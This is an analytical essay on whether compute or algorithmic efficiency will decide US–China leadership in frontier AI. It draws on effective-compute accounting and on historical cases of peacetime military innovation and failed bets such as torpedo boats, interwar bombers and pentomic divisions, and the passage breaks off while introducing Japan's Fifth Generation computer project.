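# Can states tell whether compute or algorithms will decide frontier AI leadership?

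## The two bets and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and both governments regard leadership in frontier AI as a source of economic and military power. Building such a model takes *compute*, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips in data centres) that companies use to develop, train and run AI models. It also takes *algorithms*, the procedures by which a model learns from data and produces answers. Two developers with identical chips can end up with very different models if one has better algorithms.

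A government that wants its country to lead in frontier AI has to choose where to put its money and diplomatic effort. It can bet on compute by funding chip factories, data centres and power stations, and by using export controls to keep the best chips away from rivals. Or it can bet on algorithms by training and attracting researchers, funding the search for new methods, and protecting those methods from theft. Governments can do some of both, but the two bets compete for the same budgets, and either can be a mistake. If a rival can make up for missing chips with better methods, export controls may anger allies for little gain. Excellent researchers will also give a country little advantage if their ideas are useful only on a cluster of chips it does not have.

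*The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) describes modern AI as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power. Machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. In *Foreign Affairs* the same year, Buchanan argued that policy discussions focused on data and algorithms and often neglected computing power.

Compute has since moved to the centre of the debate. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likens compute to oil because it is scarce, concentrated in few hands, controllable, and useful to both economies and armies. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Some critics object that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. IAPS answers that companies do not sell off their chips in order to become inventive, and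 that universities, which have little compute, matter less and less. This rebuts the idea that having fewer chips is an advantage overall, but it leaves open how many chips a given improvement in method is worth.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite bet in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, so protecting them was more important than export controls on chips. They are hard to protect because, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, such knowledge sits in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away.

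### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. *Training* produces a finished model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal parameters until it performs well. *Experiments* come before training and include testing new ideas, generating artificial training data, and building models that the company never releases. *Inference* is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

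Final training runs use a small part of AI companies' compute, though public discussion tends to focus on them. According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and just under 10% of that went to the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference. If the 2024 proportion still held, final runs used about 5% of the company's total compute that year.

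The size of the experimental budget complicates both bets. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, so buying chips also helps a country develop algorithms. But a follower that learns which experiments succeeded can skip the ones that failed and reproduce a model for a fraction of its original cost. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

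### What counts as an algorithmic improvement

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure an improvement by the compute it saves. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance, the new one has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. One such improvement was the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

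Better training data counts too, because it also lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and it may even be the larger part. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that few truly algorithmic improvements in recent years had a massive effect, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026, supports this at small scale. The experimenters took one publicly known model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experimenters warned against judging model research by these results, because much of it has gone into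 making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small models cannot show. Careful filtering of data may also matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good.

Because "algorithms" here includes data, a government that bets on algorithms is betting partly on brilliant researchers with new ideas and partly on the laborious work of collecting, cleaning and commissioning data, which money can buy more reliably.

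*Distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the definition badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The distilled model looks more than thirty times as efficient by the usual count, but that count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not by itself make a model better than its teacher. A state that looked only at the compute used to train the distilled model could therefore take its developer's skill at catching up as evidence that the developer could lead.

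### Effective compute

To compare a lab that has many chips with one that has good methods, researchers multiply the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the leading lab has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 10. A rival has 1 unit and an efficiency of 5, so its effective compute is 5. The rival is behind overall despite its much better algorithms. To catch up, it needs ten times the leader's efficiency, and fast progress won't help if the leader improves at the same rate.

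| Case | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal methods | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10-fold |
| Rival's methods 5 times as good | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2-fold |
| Both labs then triple their efficiency | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 15 = 15 | 2-fold |
| Leader instead copies the rival's methods | 10 × 5 = 50 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10-fold |
| Rival's methods 10 times as good | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | none |

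Each step in capability generally takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a tenfold advantage in effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyze what happens when all developers share the gains in efficiency. They distinguish an *access effect*, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, from a *performance effect*, which lets a given budget buy more performance. The access effect lets smaller developers reproduce what only the largest could do before. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets the largest developers reach new capabilities, so they keep their lead even as their old achievements spread. But if performance reaches a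 ceiling where further gains have no practical use, as with programs that read handwritten digits, the other developers catch up.

Much therefore depends on who holds the better method. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues for tighter chip controls in *2028* (2026) and describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls, since they bind its Chinese competitors. In the table, a multiplier does substitute for compute as long as only one side has it, but not once the leader also gets it through publication, theft or independent discovery. Pilz and colleagues noted that by 2023 frontier developers had become reluctant to publish, which makes exclusive methods more likely. They also noted that large developers can afford the researchers who tend to find such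 methods first, so secrecy may protect the lab with more chips at least as often as the one with fewer.

Another weakness of the simple product is that it treats efficiency as one number that holds at every scale. Some improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save more for developers with more compute. If a new method multiplied efficiency by 2 for a lab with 1 unit of compute and by 5 for a lab with 10, both labs could adopt it on the same day and the leader's advantage would still grow from tenfold to twenty-fivefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) concludes that larger developers have gained more from algorithms in this way. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the simple product as refuted by that work. Epoch AI finds the work suggestive but is wary of extrapolating from its small experiments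 to training runs a hundred thousand times larger.

Economists and AI companies still use effective compute. The documentation of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges the problem of scale and adds that algorithms may do more to lower the cost of existing capabilities than to create new ones. It keeps the concept as a useful abstraction. That seems right for accounting, but a forecast of who will lead based on effective compute is only as good as its guess about each side's efficiency.

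### Three meanings of leadership

A country can lead by having the best model, by running the most copies of good models, or by putting AI to use in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition, and Kahl and Mitre count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. But most of the disagreement about compute and algorithms concerns these three kinds of leadership, and whether compute or algorithms will decide the leader may differ for each.

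Building the best model depends on the effective compute that a single developer can use, including for experiments. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stresses that a national total can mislead here, because a country with fewer chips might still compete at the frontier if it gathered enough of them in one place. An exclusive method could also help most in building the best model, since one lab needs it only once.

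The number of copies of a model that a country can run depends on how many chips it has available for inference and how much compute each copy needs. A breakthrough in training does little to raise that number unless it also reduces the compute needed to run the finished model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from spring 2025, forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The forecast of parity looks premature, since Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, still put American labs six to nine months ahead in November 2026, with roughly seven times China's compute. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the one that could run several times as many copies would have an advantage. Algorithms also affect how many copies a country can run, though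 these are partly different from the algorithms that improve training. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes Chinese labs' work on designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and on storing a model's parameters in less precise numbers.

A country's use of AI in its economy and armed forces may not depend much on either bet. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and government. Many Chinese companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and China has a deep supply chain for robots. Kahl and Mitre observe that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, even though American AI companies are strong. A country can thus use a model it could not have trained, if it has the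 chips to run it and institutions willing to change.

Anthropic considers having the best model the most important advantage, because capability drives adoption and because frontier models increasingly help to build their successors. But it accepts that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. If AI comes to do most AI research, having the best model will be harder to separate from running the most copies, because the copies will be doing the research.

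### Past progress, today's ranking and the future

A state might want to know what drove past progress in AI, what explains today's ranking, or what will decide the future ranking. Only the answer to the last question can guide a new investment, but nearly all the data concern the first two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this tendency to replace the question that matters with one that researchers can measure.

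The factors that drive AI progress can be completely different from those that determine who leads. When both labs in the table tripled their efficiency, algorithms accounted for all of the growth but none of the gap between them. Even if a government knew for certain that better algorithms drove most of the past decade's progress, it would still not know whether algorithms can overcome a lead in chips.

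Today's ranking is more relevant, but it has too many causes. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate's judiciary committee in April 2026 that distillation helps Chinese companies follow quickly, but that several other factors matter at least as much. These include genuine innovation by Chinese scientists and poor security at American companies, which creates opportunities for theft (Toner, 2026). Any forecast depends on the mix of these causes, because innovation might carry a follower into the lead, whereas distillation requires a more advanced model to copy.

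Past progress also took place while compute was growing fast, so nobody has observed what algorithms would have achieved without that growth. If most of the gains were scale-dependent, this suggests that progress would slow once compute stopped growing. Forethought shows that the opposite inference is also possible, because if each new scale of compute opens up methods that did not work before, the next scale may open up methods unlike any in the record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers short of chips might have looked for different methods, and researchers in China may be doing so now.

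The usual measurements also leave out the work that first makes a capability possible. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), but cautioned that they had counted only the savings made after the capability first appeared. The gain from the earlier work would have been far larger. Efficiency records like this one help show how soon a follower can afford what the leader already has, but are much less informative about who will reach the next capability first.

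A state also can't rely on small experiments to find out which methods are transformative. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest at small scale. A lab may therefore have to commit a great deal of compute before it can tell that a method is transformative. The country with the fewest chips is the least able to recognise an unexpected algorithmic advance early, even though it has the most to gain from one.

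## What scholars say about military innovation in peacetime

Armed forces have long faced a similar problem. A navy in the 1920s had to divide its spending between battleships and aircraft carriers, and could not find out which would win a war until it fought one. Since the 1980s, political scientists have developed theories of how armed forces make such choices. These theories are the nearest precedent for a state choosing between compute and algorithms.

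Peacetime makes the choice hard because nothing tests it properly. Commanders can rehearse their decisions in war games and move real ships and troops in exercises, but no exercise includes an enemy who is trying to kill them, and the more realistic exercises are expensive and dangerous. Over a long peace, new rivals may also appear, and civilian industry produces technologies that any of them might use. Even when a choice is correct, confirmation may come very late. The US Navy commissioned its first carrier in 1922. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the Navy ended its battleship programme only after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when it cancelled an entire planned class of ships.

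### Alarmed civilians or senior officers

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the two world wars. He treated armed forces as bureaucracies, which guard their budgets and independence and dislike disrupting their routines. He argued that they seldom change much unless the balance of power turns against their country and civilian leaders are alarmed enough to intervene, often with help from officers whose own service has ignored their unconventional ideas. The best-known example is British air defence. The Royal Air Force's leaders preferred bombers, but in the late 1930s, as Germany rearmed, ministers made them spend more on the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain.

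Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), disputes this account. The air force had already built the warning and command system that radar fitted into, so Rosen argues that the ministers only sped up a change that was under way. Civilians can rarely do more than that, because they do not decide which officers are promoted. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for fighting guerrillas. The army formally complied, but little changed because specialising in such work did not help an officer's career.

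In Rosen's own explanation, innovation begins when respected senior officers notice a large shift in technology or in their country's position. They work out a *theory of victory*, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They then turn this theory into new everyday tasks and create a path to high rank for younger officers who do them well. The new way of fighting replaces the old one as these officers rise, which can take a generation.

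*Predicting Military Innovation*, a RAND study by Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), gives Rosen some support. They tested hypotheses from both theories on the Israeli armed forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army in the late 1960s, and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s. Their list of signs that a military will innovate includes senior champions and open career paths, but not civilian intervention. However, all three cases were successes, so the study can't show whether militaries that failed also had champions.

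### How the US Navy learned to use carriers

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the navy's admirals thought mainly in terms of battleships and wanted aircraft to act as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

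American intelligence knew little about Japanese plans, so officers reasoned from what they could be sure of, which was that the United States had commitments across the Pacific and that aircraft were getting better. At the Naval War College they played out battles between fleets that included carriers nobody had yet built. *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the interwar years, credits these games with producing a carrier doctrine before the navy had an operational carrier. One lesson was that aircraft did the most damage when a carrier launched many at once.

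Joseph Reeves, who had worked on the games, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested this at sea. The crew of the *Langley*, a small experimental carrier, learned to land, park and relaunch aircraft so quickly that the ship went from operating fewer than fifteen to more than forty. In the fleet exercise of January 1929, the much larger *Saratoga* left the main force and launched a mock dawn raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires judged the raid a success but also ruled that the other side had sunk the carrier, so an admiral could cite the exercise as evidence for or against relying on carriers.

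Because the evidence for carriers was so mixed, the idea needed protection inside the US Navy, and William Moffett, the admiral in charge of naval aviation, provided it. He had commanded a battleship, and other senior officers trusted him. He promoted a scheme that trained some of them as aviation observers, so that men who already had the rank to command a carrier also knew something about flying. Young pilots could see that flying might lead to high command. Billy Mitchell, an army officer who campaigned in public for air power, attracted far more attention, but Rosen judges that he mostly hardened resistance. The Royal Navy, which had invented the carrier, also had enthusiasts for it, but it offered fliers no comparable route to high command and fell behind.

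If Posen is right, a government will change course when a rival's progress in AI frightens it, and it can redirect even a reluctant industry. It would probably turn to compute first, because ministers can pay for data centres and ban chip exports but cannot order someone to invent a better algorithm. If Rosen is right, buying chips achieves little by itself, and a new algorithm succeeds when senior researchers back it and the people who master it are promoted and given a share of the compute for experiments. The lab with the most chips could then be at a disadvantage, because researchers who built their careers on ever larger training runs may be slow to accept a method that makes size matter less.

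Isaacson and colleagues add that a state short of resources has reason to seek a different way of fighting rather than copy the leader's, as North Vietnam did against American air power. By the same reasoning, a country short of chips should bet on algorithms. But all of this concerns what states and organisations will try, not whether it will work, since an alarmed minister can fund the wrong thing and a well-placed champion can promote a bad idea.

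### Choosing weapons without knowing the enemy's

Rosen treats the choice of new technology as a separate problem. He found that knowledge of what the enemy was developing seldom guided American research before, during or just after the Second World War. There was little intelligence about foreign technology, and much of it never reached the people choosing projects. In the main exception, British analysts discovered the radio beams that guided German bombers by interrogating prisoners and examining wrecked aircraft, and quickly told people who could act on the discovery. The analysts had a narrow question and physical evidence to answer it with, while American planners trying to assess Soviet missiles a few years later had neither.

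Planners who know neither what the enemy will have nor which of their own projects will work can respond in two ways. They can buy equipment that is useful in many kinds of war, such as aircraft carriers, but this tends to be expensive. Or they can develop several alternatives as far as prototypes and put off mass production until they know more. Rosen favours prototypes, and the leading example is the guided missile. *The Path to Prototype Warfare* (Kozloski 2017) describes how the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concentrated on basic research in the late 1940s, and how the Pentagon moved quickly to full production when the Korean War raised demand. The first intercontinental missiles also benefited from waiting. They had looked doubtful but became very attractive once physicists made the hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile to carry, and engineers already had designs to work from.

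This record counts against committing everything early to either compute or algorithms, but the comparison with AI is weak on cost. A few prototype missiles cost far less than an arsenal and gave a fair idea of how the arsenal would perform. In AI, the benefit of a scale-dependent algorithm may appear only on a very large cluster. A state that waits to buy chips until it knows which methods work may therefore never find out, because it needs the chips to test them.

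Rosen also admits that he found no clear American case of an innovation that turned out badly, so his book is more useful for learning how good choices succeeded than for estimating how often confident choices fail.

### How long an advantage lasts

Other scholars have asked how long a country keeps its advantage after it innovates. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that this depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. If money is the main obstacle, rich states adopt the innovation first and the existing powers stay on top. If the main obstacle is organisational, the leading power may fail to adapt, and the balance of power can shift. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy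 had worked on it for twenty years and was only starting to become competent.

Horowitz applied this theory to AI in 2018. The more computing hardware it takes to create an algorithm, the fewer countries can do it, but the finished algorithm is software and can spread easily. Technologies with commercial uses also spread faster than purely military ones. A lead in compute should therefore last longer than a lead in algorithms. Horowitz also wrote that running a finished algorithm takes dramatically less computing power than training it. That may hold for a single use, but running models for hundreds of millions of users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Compute may therefore protect a leader for longer than Horowitz expected, even after a rival has copied its best model.

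In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. This takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He doubts the usual view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mass production through more of its industries and became the strongest economy. Steckler (2026) draws on Ding's work in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* to make the same point about armed forces.

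If Ding is right, having the best model is the wrong goal for a government, whether it pursues that goal through compute or algorithms. Compute would matter for running models across the whole economy, and algorithms would matter mainly when they made models cheaper to run or easier to use. Ding's cases are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because electricity could not do the research needed to improve it. If AI systems come to do most AI research, leading in one sector could matter much more than it did in the nineteenth century.

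In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explain why a weapon can be hard to copy even when its secrets leak. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years, largely because its existing industries could supply most of what it needed. A modern stealth fighter has so many parts, and their interactions are so hard to predict, that much of the knowledge needed to build one lies in the experience of the teams that have done it. China obtained extensive information about American stealth fighters, partly by hacking, but still struggled for years to match them, especially their engines. Horowitz agrees that complexity slows imitation but considers stealth an outlier, uniquely hard to copy among the military technologies of several centuries.

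Horowitz's theory and Gilli and Gilli's theory both imply that a country that can make advanced chips should keep its advantage for some time, because the chips are expensive and making them takes long experience with very complex machinery. The two theories conflict on algorithms. Horowitz's distinction between hardware and software implies that algorithms spread fast, while Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that they may not if training a frontier model is more like building a stealth fighter than following a published formula.

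Kyle Dotterrer, an army research scientist, sides with Horowitz in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Dotterrer argues that ideas such as the Transformer cross borders within months or even weeks, through papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. Advantage then goes to whoever has the compute, the skilled people and the fastest adoption. But the examples are mostly ideas that their inventors published, so they are weak evidence about methods that labs now keep secret. Dotterrer also accepts that fitting a model to a particular military task takes knowledge that is hard to transfer. Running a very large training cluster may take similar knowledge, in which case a rival could read about a leader's methods and still be unable to use them.

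Dotterrer is also less confident than Horowitz or the Gillis about a lead in chips, because chips are sold worldwide and governments cannot intercept them the way they can intercept enriched uranium. This is compatible with the argument about complexity, since a country that cannot make advanced chips may still manage to buy them. In that case, the makers keep their advantage only as long as they can control sales.

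### Faster feedback, though not about war

These theories mostly describe armed forces, but frontier AI is built by companies that sell their models openly, and outside testers publish new evaluations every week. The US Navy waited twenty years to find out how well carriers worked, whereas a lab that neglects a better method can lose customers within months. A researcher whose lab rejects an idea can also take it to a competitor or found a company, and naval officers in the 1920s had no comparable option. A mistaken theory of victory should therefore not last as long in an AI lab as in an interwar fleet, at least where investors will fund the dissenters.

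Most of this feedback measures how well models answer questions, write software and attract customers. It reveals little about their use in war, and Rosen's wartime cases suggest that this gap matters, because even armed forces at war can measure the wrong thing. In the First World War, the British army saw the tank's value only once it judged battles by the manpower they used up instead of the ground they gained. In the Second World War, American submarines were sinking Japanese merchant ships long before the navy understood how the losses were affecting Japan's economy.

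Steckler describes a recent parallel in the American air campaign against Iran. Before AI, operators could process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision in the Maven targeting system raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days but struggled to achieve favourable strategic results. A government that judged by target counts would conclude that better models had transformed its power, although the course of the war would not support that conclusion.

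The war in Ukraine is the most direct test of AI in battle. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider, host of the *ChinaTalk* podcast, that average drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20% of the time, while drones that AI guides over the final stretch hit more than 80%. This is strong evidence that AI matters in war, but it has little to do with the race for the best model. One Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $300 per drone, according to Steckler, and the best object-detection models that run on such small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. The main limit on these drones is the weight, power and computing capacity that each can carry. Algorithms that fit good models onto small chips would ease that limit, while a larger data centre would not do so directly.

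The obstacles that Posen and Rosen described persist within armed forces. The US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in 2025, and Steckler doubts that the army will transform how it fights any faster. The Pentagon now wants commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. In December 2025 the army created a career track for AI officers, as Rosen's theory would recommend. But Dotterrer reports that graduates of the army's AI Scholars programme have had worse promotion results than the army as a whole, because the four-year programme makes them miss assignments they need to advance. Horowitz described to Schneider a related worry that American companies will make the breakthroughs but their government will adopt them slowly, while China will get there later but put them to use sooner.

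Steckler expects that a major war against an equal opponent would lower most of these barriers, since fear would loosen budgets and speed up reviews, but it could not quickly solve every technical and industrial problem. The change might also come too late, because the armed forces would have to redesign their doctrine, training and supply lines while fighting. To build autonomous drones in large numbers, they would also need substitutes, which nobody yet makes, for Chinese components.

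## Past bets on a decisive capability that failed

Rosen studied mostly successes, but four failures better show how a confident choice goes wrong: France's torpedo boats in the 1880s, the interwar bomber theories, the US Army's nuclear-age divisions in the 1950s, and Japan's Fifth Generation computers in the 1980s. Each time, the people in charge had at least an arguable case, and critics had usually noticed some of the problems in advance.

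### France's torpedo boats

France in the 1880s could not build as many battleships as Britain. A group of French naval officers and journalists, the *Jeune École* or "Young School", thought new technology could overcome this disadvantage. Canuel (2018), in *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole*, traces their thinking to Captain Richild Grivel, who argued in 1869 that France should avoid the Royal Navy's twenty thousand cannon and attack Britain's fifty thousand merchant ships. This, he argued, would raise insurance rates until nobody trusted British ships with cargo. Théophile Aube, another officer, went further and expected small, fast, cheap torpedo boats to replace battleships as the basis of naval power.

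The evidence came from two minor naval campaigns. Russian boats sank a Turkish steamer with self-propelled torpedoes during the war of 1877–78, and French torpedo boats damaged modern Chinese warships in 1884–85. Most of the ships hit were at anchor, so the attacks proved that a torpedo could sink a large ship but not that a small boat could find and reach one on the open sea.

Politics made the idea more attractive than this evidence justified. The Naval Review's *What does the French 'Jeune Ecole' theory teach us* cites the press law of 1881, which let non-specialists argue about naval strategy in print, and members of parliament who embraced the torpedo boat as a simple, decisive solution. One republican deputy called the battleship a symbol of Bonapartism and praised the torpedo boat's small crew as more democratic.

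Aube became navy minister in January 1886 and immediately stopped work on four battleships. He asked for 120 torpedo boats, 50 small gunboats, 16 cruisers and three armoured mother ships for the torpedo boats. He also tested his theory. Torpedo boats made a rough winter passage from the Atlantic ports to Toulon, and in the summer of 1886 they faced battleships in large manoeuvres. They could get close enough to fire, but they could stay at sea for only a few days and could not see far. The organisers had arranged for the two sides to meet, so nobody learned whether the boats could find a fleet by themselves, and nobody properly explored how battleships might defend themselves. Supporters and opponents each interpreted the results as they wished. Aube planned a harder exercise for 1887, in which the boats would have had to intercept a fleet sailing from Toulon to Brest, but he lost office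 that May and his successor cancelled it.

Britain responded by ordering a large number of its own torpedo boats in 1884 and, in 1889, committing to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined. Navies also fitted quick-firing guns and developed the destroyer to hunt torpedo boats. France had twenty navy ministers between December 1887 and February 1906, many of whom reversed their predecessors' plans. Its 1890 building programme included 220 small torpedo boats but no money for the mother ships and overseas coaling stations on which Aube's strategy depended. When France and Britain nearly went to war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, France had to back down. Canuel judges that raids on British trade would have taken effect only long after the confrontation was over.

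The torpedo eventually did much of what Aube had hoped. In the First World War, German submarines used it against British merchant shipping, and fear of it helped keep the British battle fleet in port. Canuel quotes the French strategist Hervé Coutau-Bégarie as saying that Aube's fault was perhaps "to be right too early". A planner in 1886 could have known that torpedo boats lacked range, since the navy had just measured it, but could hardly have known that the submarine would solve the problem thirty years later.

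### Bombers between the world wars

In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Many airmen in Europe and the United States agreed, and some expected bombing to break a country's economy or its people's will without a long war on land. British planners multiplied the casualties per ton of bombs from German raids in the First World War by the tonnage Germany might drop in a new war. By 1937 they expected about 600,000 deaths in the first two months. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years of war.

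Baldwin's 1932 forecast that the bomber would always get through was reasonable at the time. Fighters were not much faster than bombers, and they rarely had enough warning to climb to a raid before it passed. But in February 1935, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft from miles away. By the summer of 1940 the forecast was out of date. Britain had a chain of radar stations, much faster fighters, and control rooms that directed the fighters to each raid. The German air force lost so many bombers by day that it turned mainly to night attacks.

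Britain and the United States had to relearn this over Germany. In December 1939, German fighters shot down 12 of 22 British bombers in a single daylight raid. The Royal Air Force also switched to bombing at night, when its crews often could not find their targets. A British analysis of aerial photographs in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked a target had come within five miles of it. American commanders believed that heavily armed bombers in close formation could protect themselves. In October 1943, they sent 291 bombers without long-range escort to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60. American bombers could fly deep into Germany with bearable losses only after long-range fighters began escorting them all the way in early 1944.

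The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) put the air forces' share of war production at 40 to 50% in Britain and 35% in the United States, though these figures overstate the bet on bombers because they include fighters and other aircraft. The Survey, which examined the results on the ground, found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. German aircraft deliveries rose from about 15,600 in 1942, before the Allies had attacked the aircraft factories, to nearly 40,000 in 1944. Civilian morale fell, but people kept working as long as they had the means.

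Other targets mattered far more. After the Allies turned to oil targets in the spring of 1944, aviation fuel output from Germany's synthetic fuel plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Survey's report, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009), concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. But the prewar theory that bombers could win quickly and without first defeating the enemy's fighters had failed.

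The weakness in the theory that bombers would get through was partly visible in the 1930s, before the invention of radar exposed it. German bombers had switched from day to night raids on Britain in 1917 as the defences improved, and after heavy losses in May 1918 they never raided London again. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the US Army's air school, did not know about radar but argued that fighters could stop bombers if a network of ground observers gave them early warning. The school continued to teach that bombers would get through.

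### The US Army's nuclear-age divisions

In the 1950s, the US Army bet on small nuclear weapons as its budget shrank. President Eisenhower relied on the air force's nuclear bombers to deter the Soviet Union and saw less need for a large army. *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, a RAND history, records that the army's budget fell from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion in 1961, and its divisions from 20 to 14. Army leaders came to believe that small, accurate nuclear weapons would decide the next land war and let outnumbered American troops win it. They also hoped that building a force around these weapons would bring the army a share of the country's nuclear spending.

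In 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, pushed through a new *pentomic* division. It had five battle groups of about 1,400 soldiers each in place of three larger regiments. The groups would spread out so that none offered a worthwhile nuclear target, gather quickly to attack, and scatter again. Each was large enough to fight alone and small enough that the division could survive losing it. The army reorganised its infantry and airborne divisions this way, but its armoured divisions kept most of their old structure.

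The pentomic division depended on rapid movement, but it had only enough armoured carriers and large trucks to move one battle group at a time. Its radios were inadequate for controlling scattered troops, and a battle group could not sustain a long fight on its own. The army also expected the division to do two incompatible jobs: use small mobile units to find targets and drive the enemy into the open in a nuclear battle, and seize and hold ground in a conventional war. From 1961 the army replaced it with the ROAD division, in which commanders could combine interchangeable battalions to suit the mission. The change fitted President Kennedy's view that smaller wars were much more likely than a general nuclear war.

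Pentomic divisions never fought on a nuclear battlefield, so this judgment is about their design rather than their performance. Army planners had also intended the design as a stopgap. Still, they could have found its worst faults in advance, for example by counting the trucks. In the 1955 exercises that tested an earlier atomic design, commanders could use only scripted nuclear strikes, so the army never learned how such weapons would affect troop movements. Taylor's predecessor, Matthew Ridgway, had warned that depending on nuclear weapons would leave the country with an all-or-nothing choice.

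### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's bet is the closest of the four to today's choice because it covered both computing hardware and the methods to run on it. By the end of the 1970s, Japanese computer makers had caught up with their foreign rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted them to lead. A committee held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*) and chose to pursue machines that would reason from stored knowledge. Programmers would express facts and rules in a *logic programming* language such as Prolog, and about a thousand processors working in parallel would derive the conclusions. The target speed was between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second.

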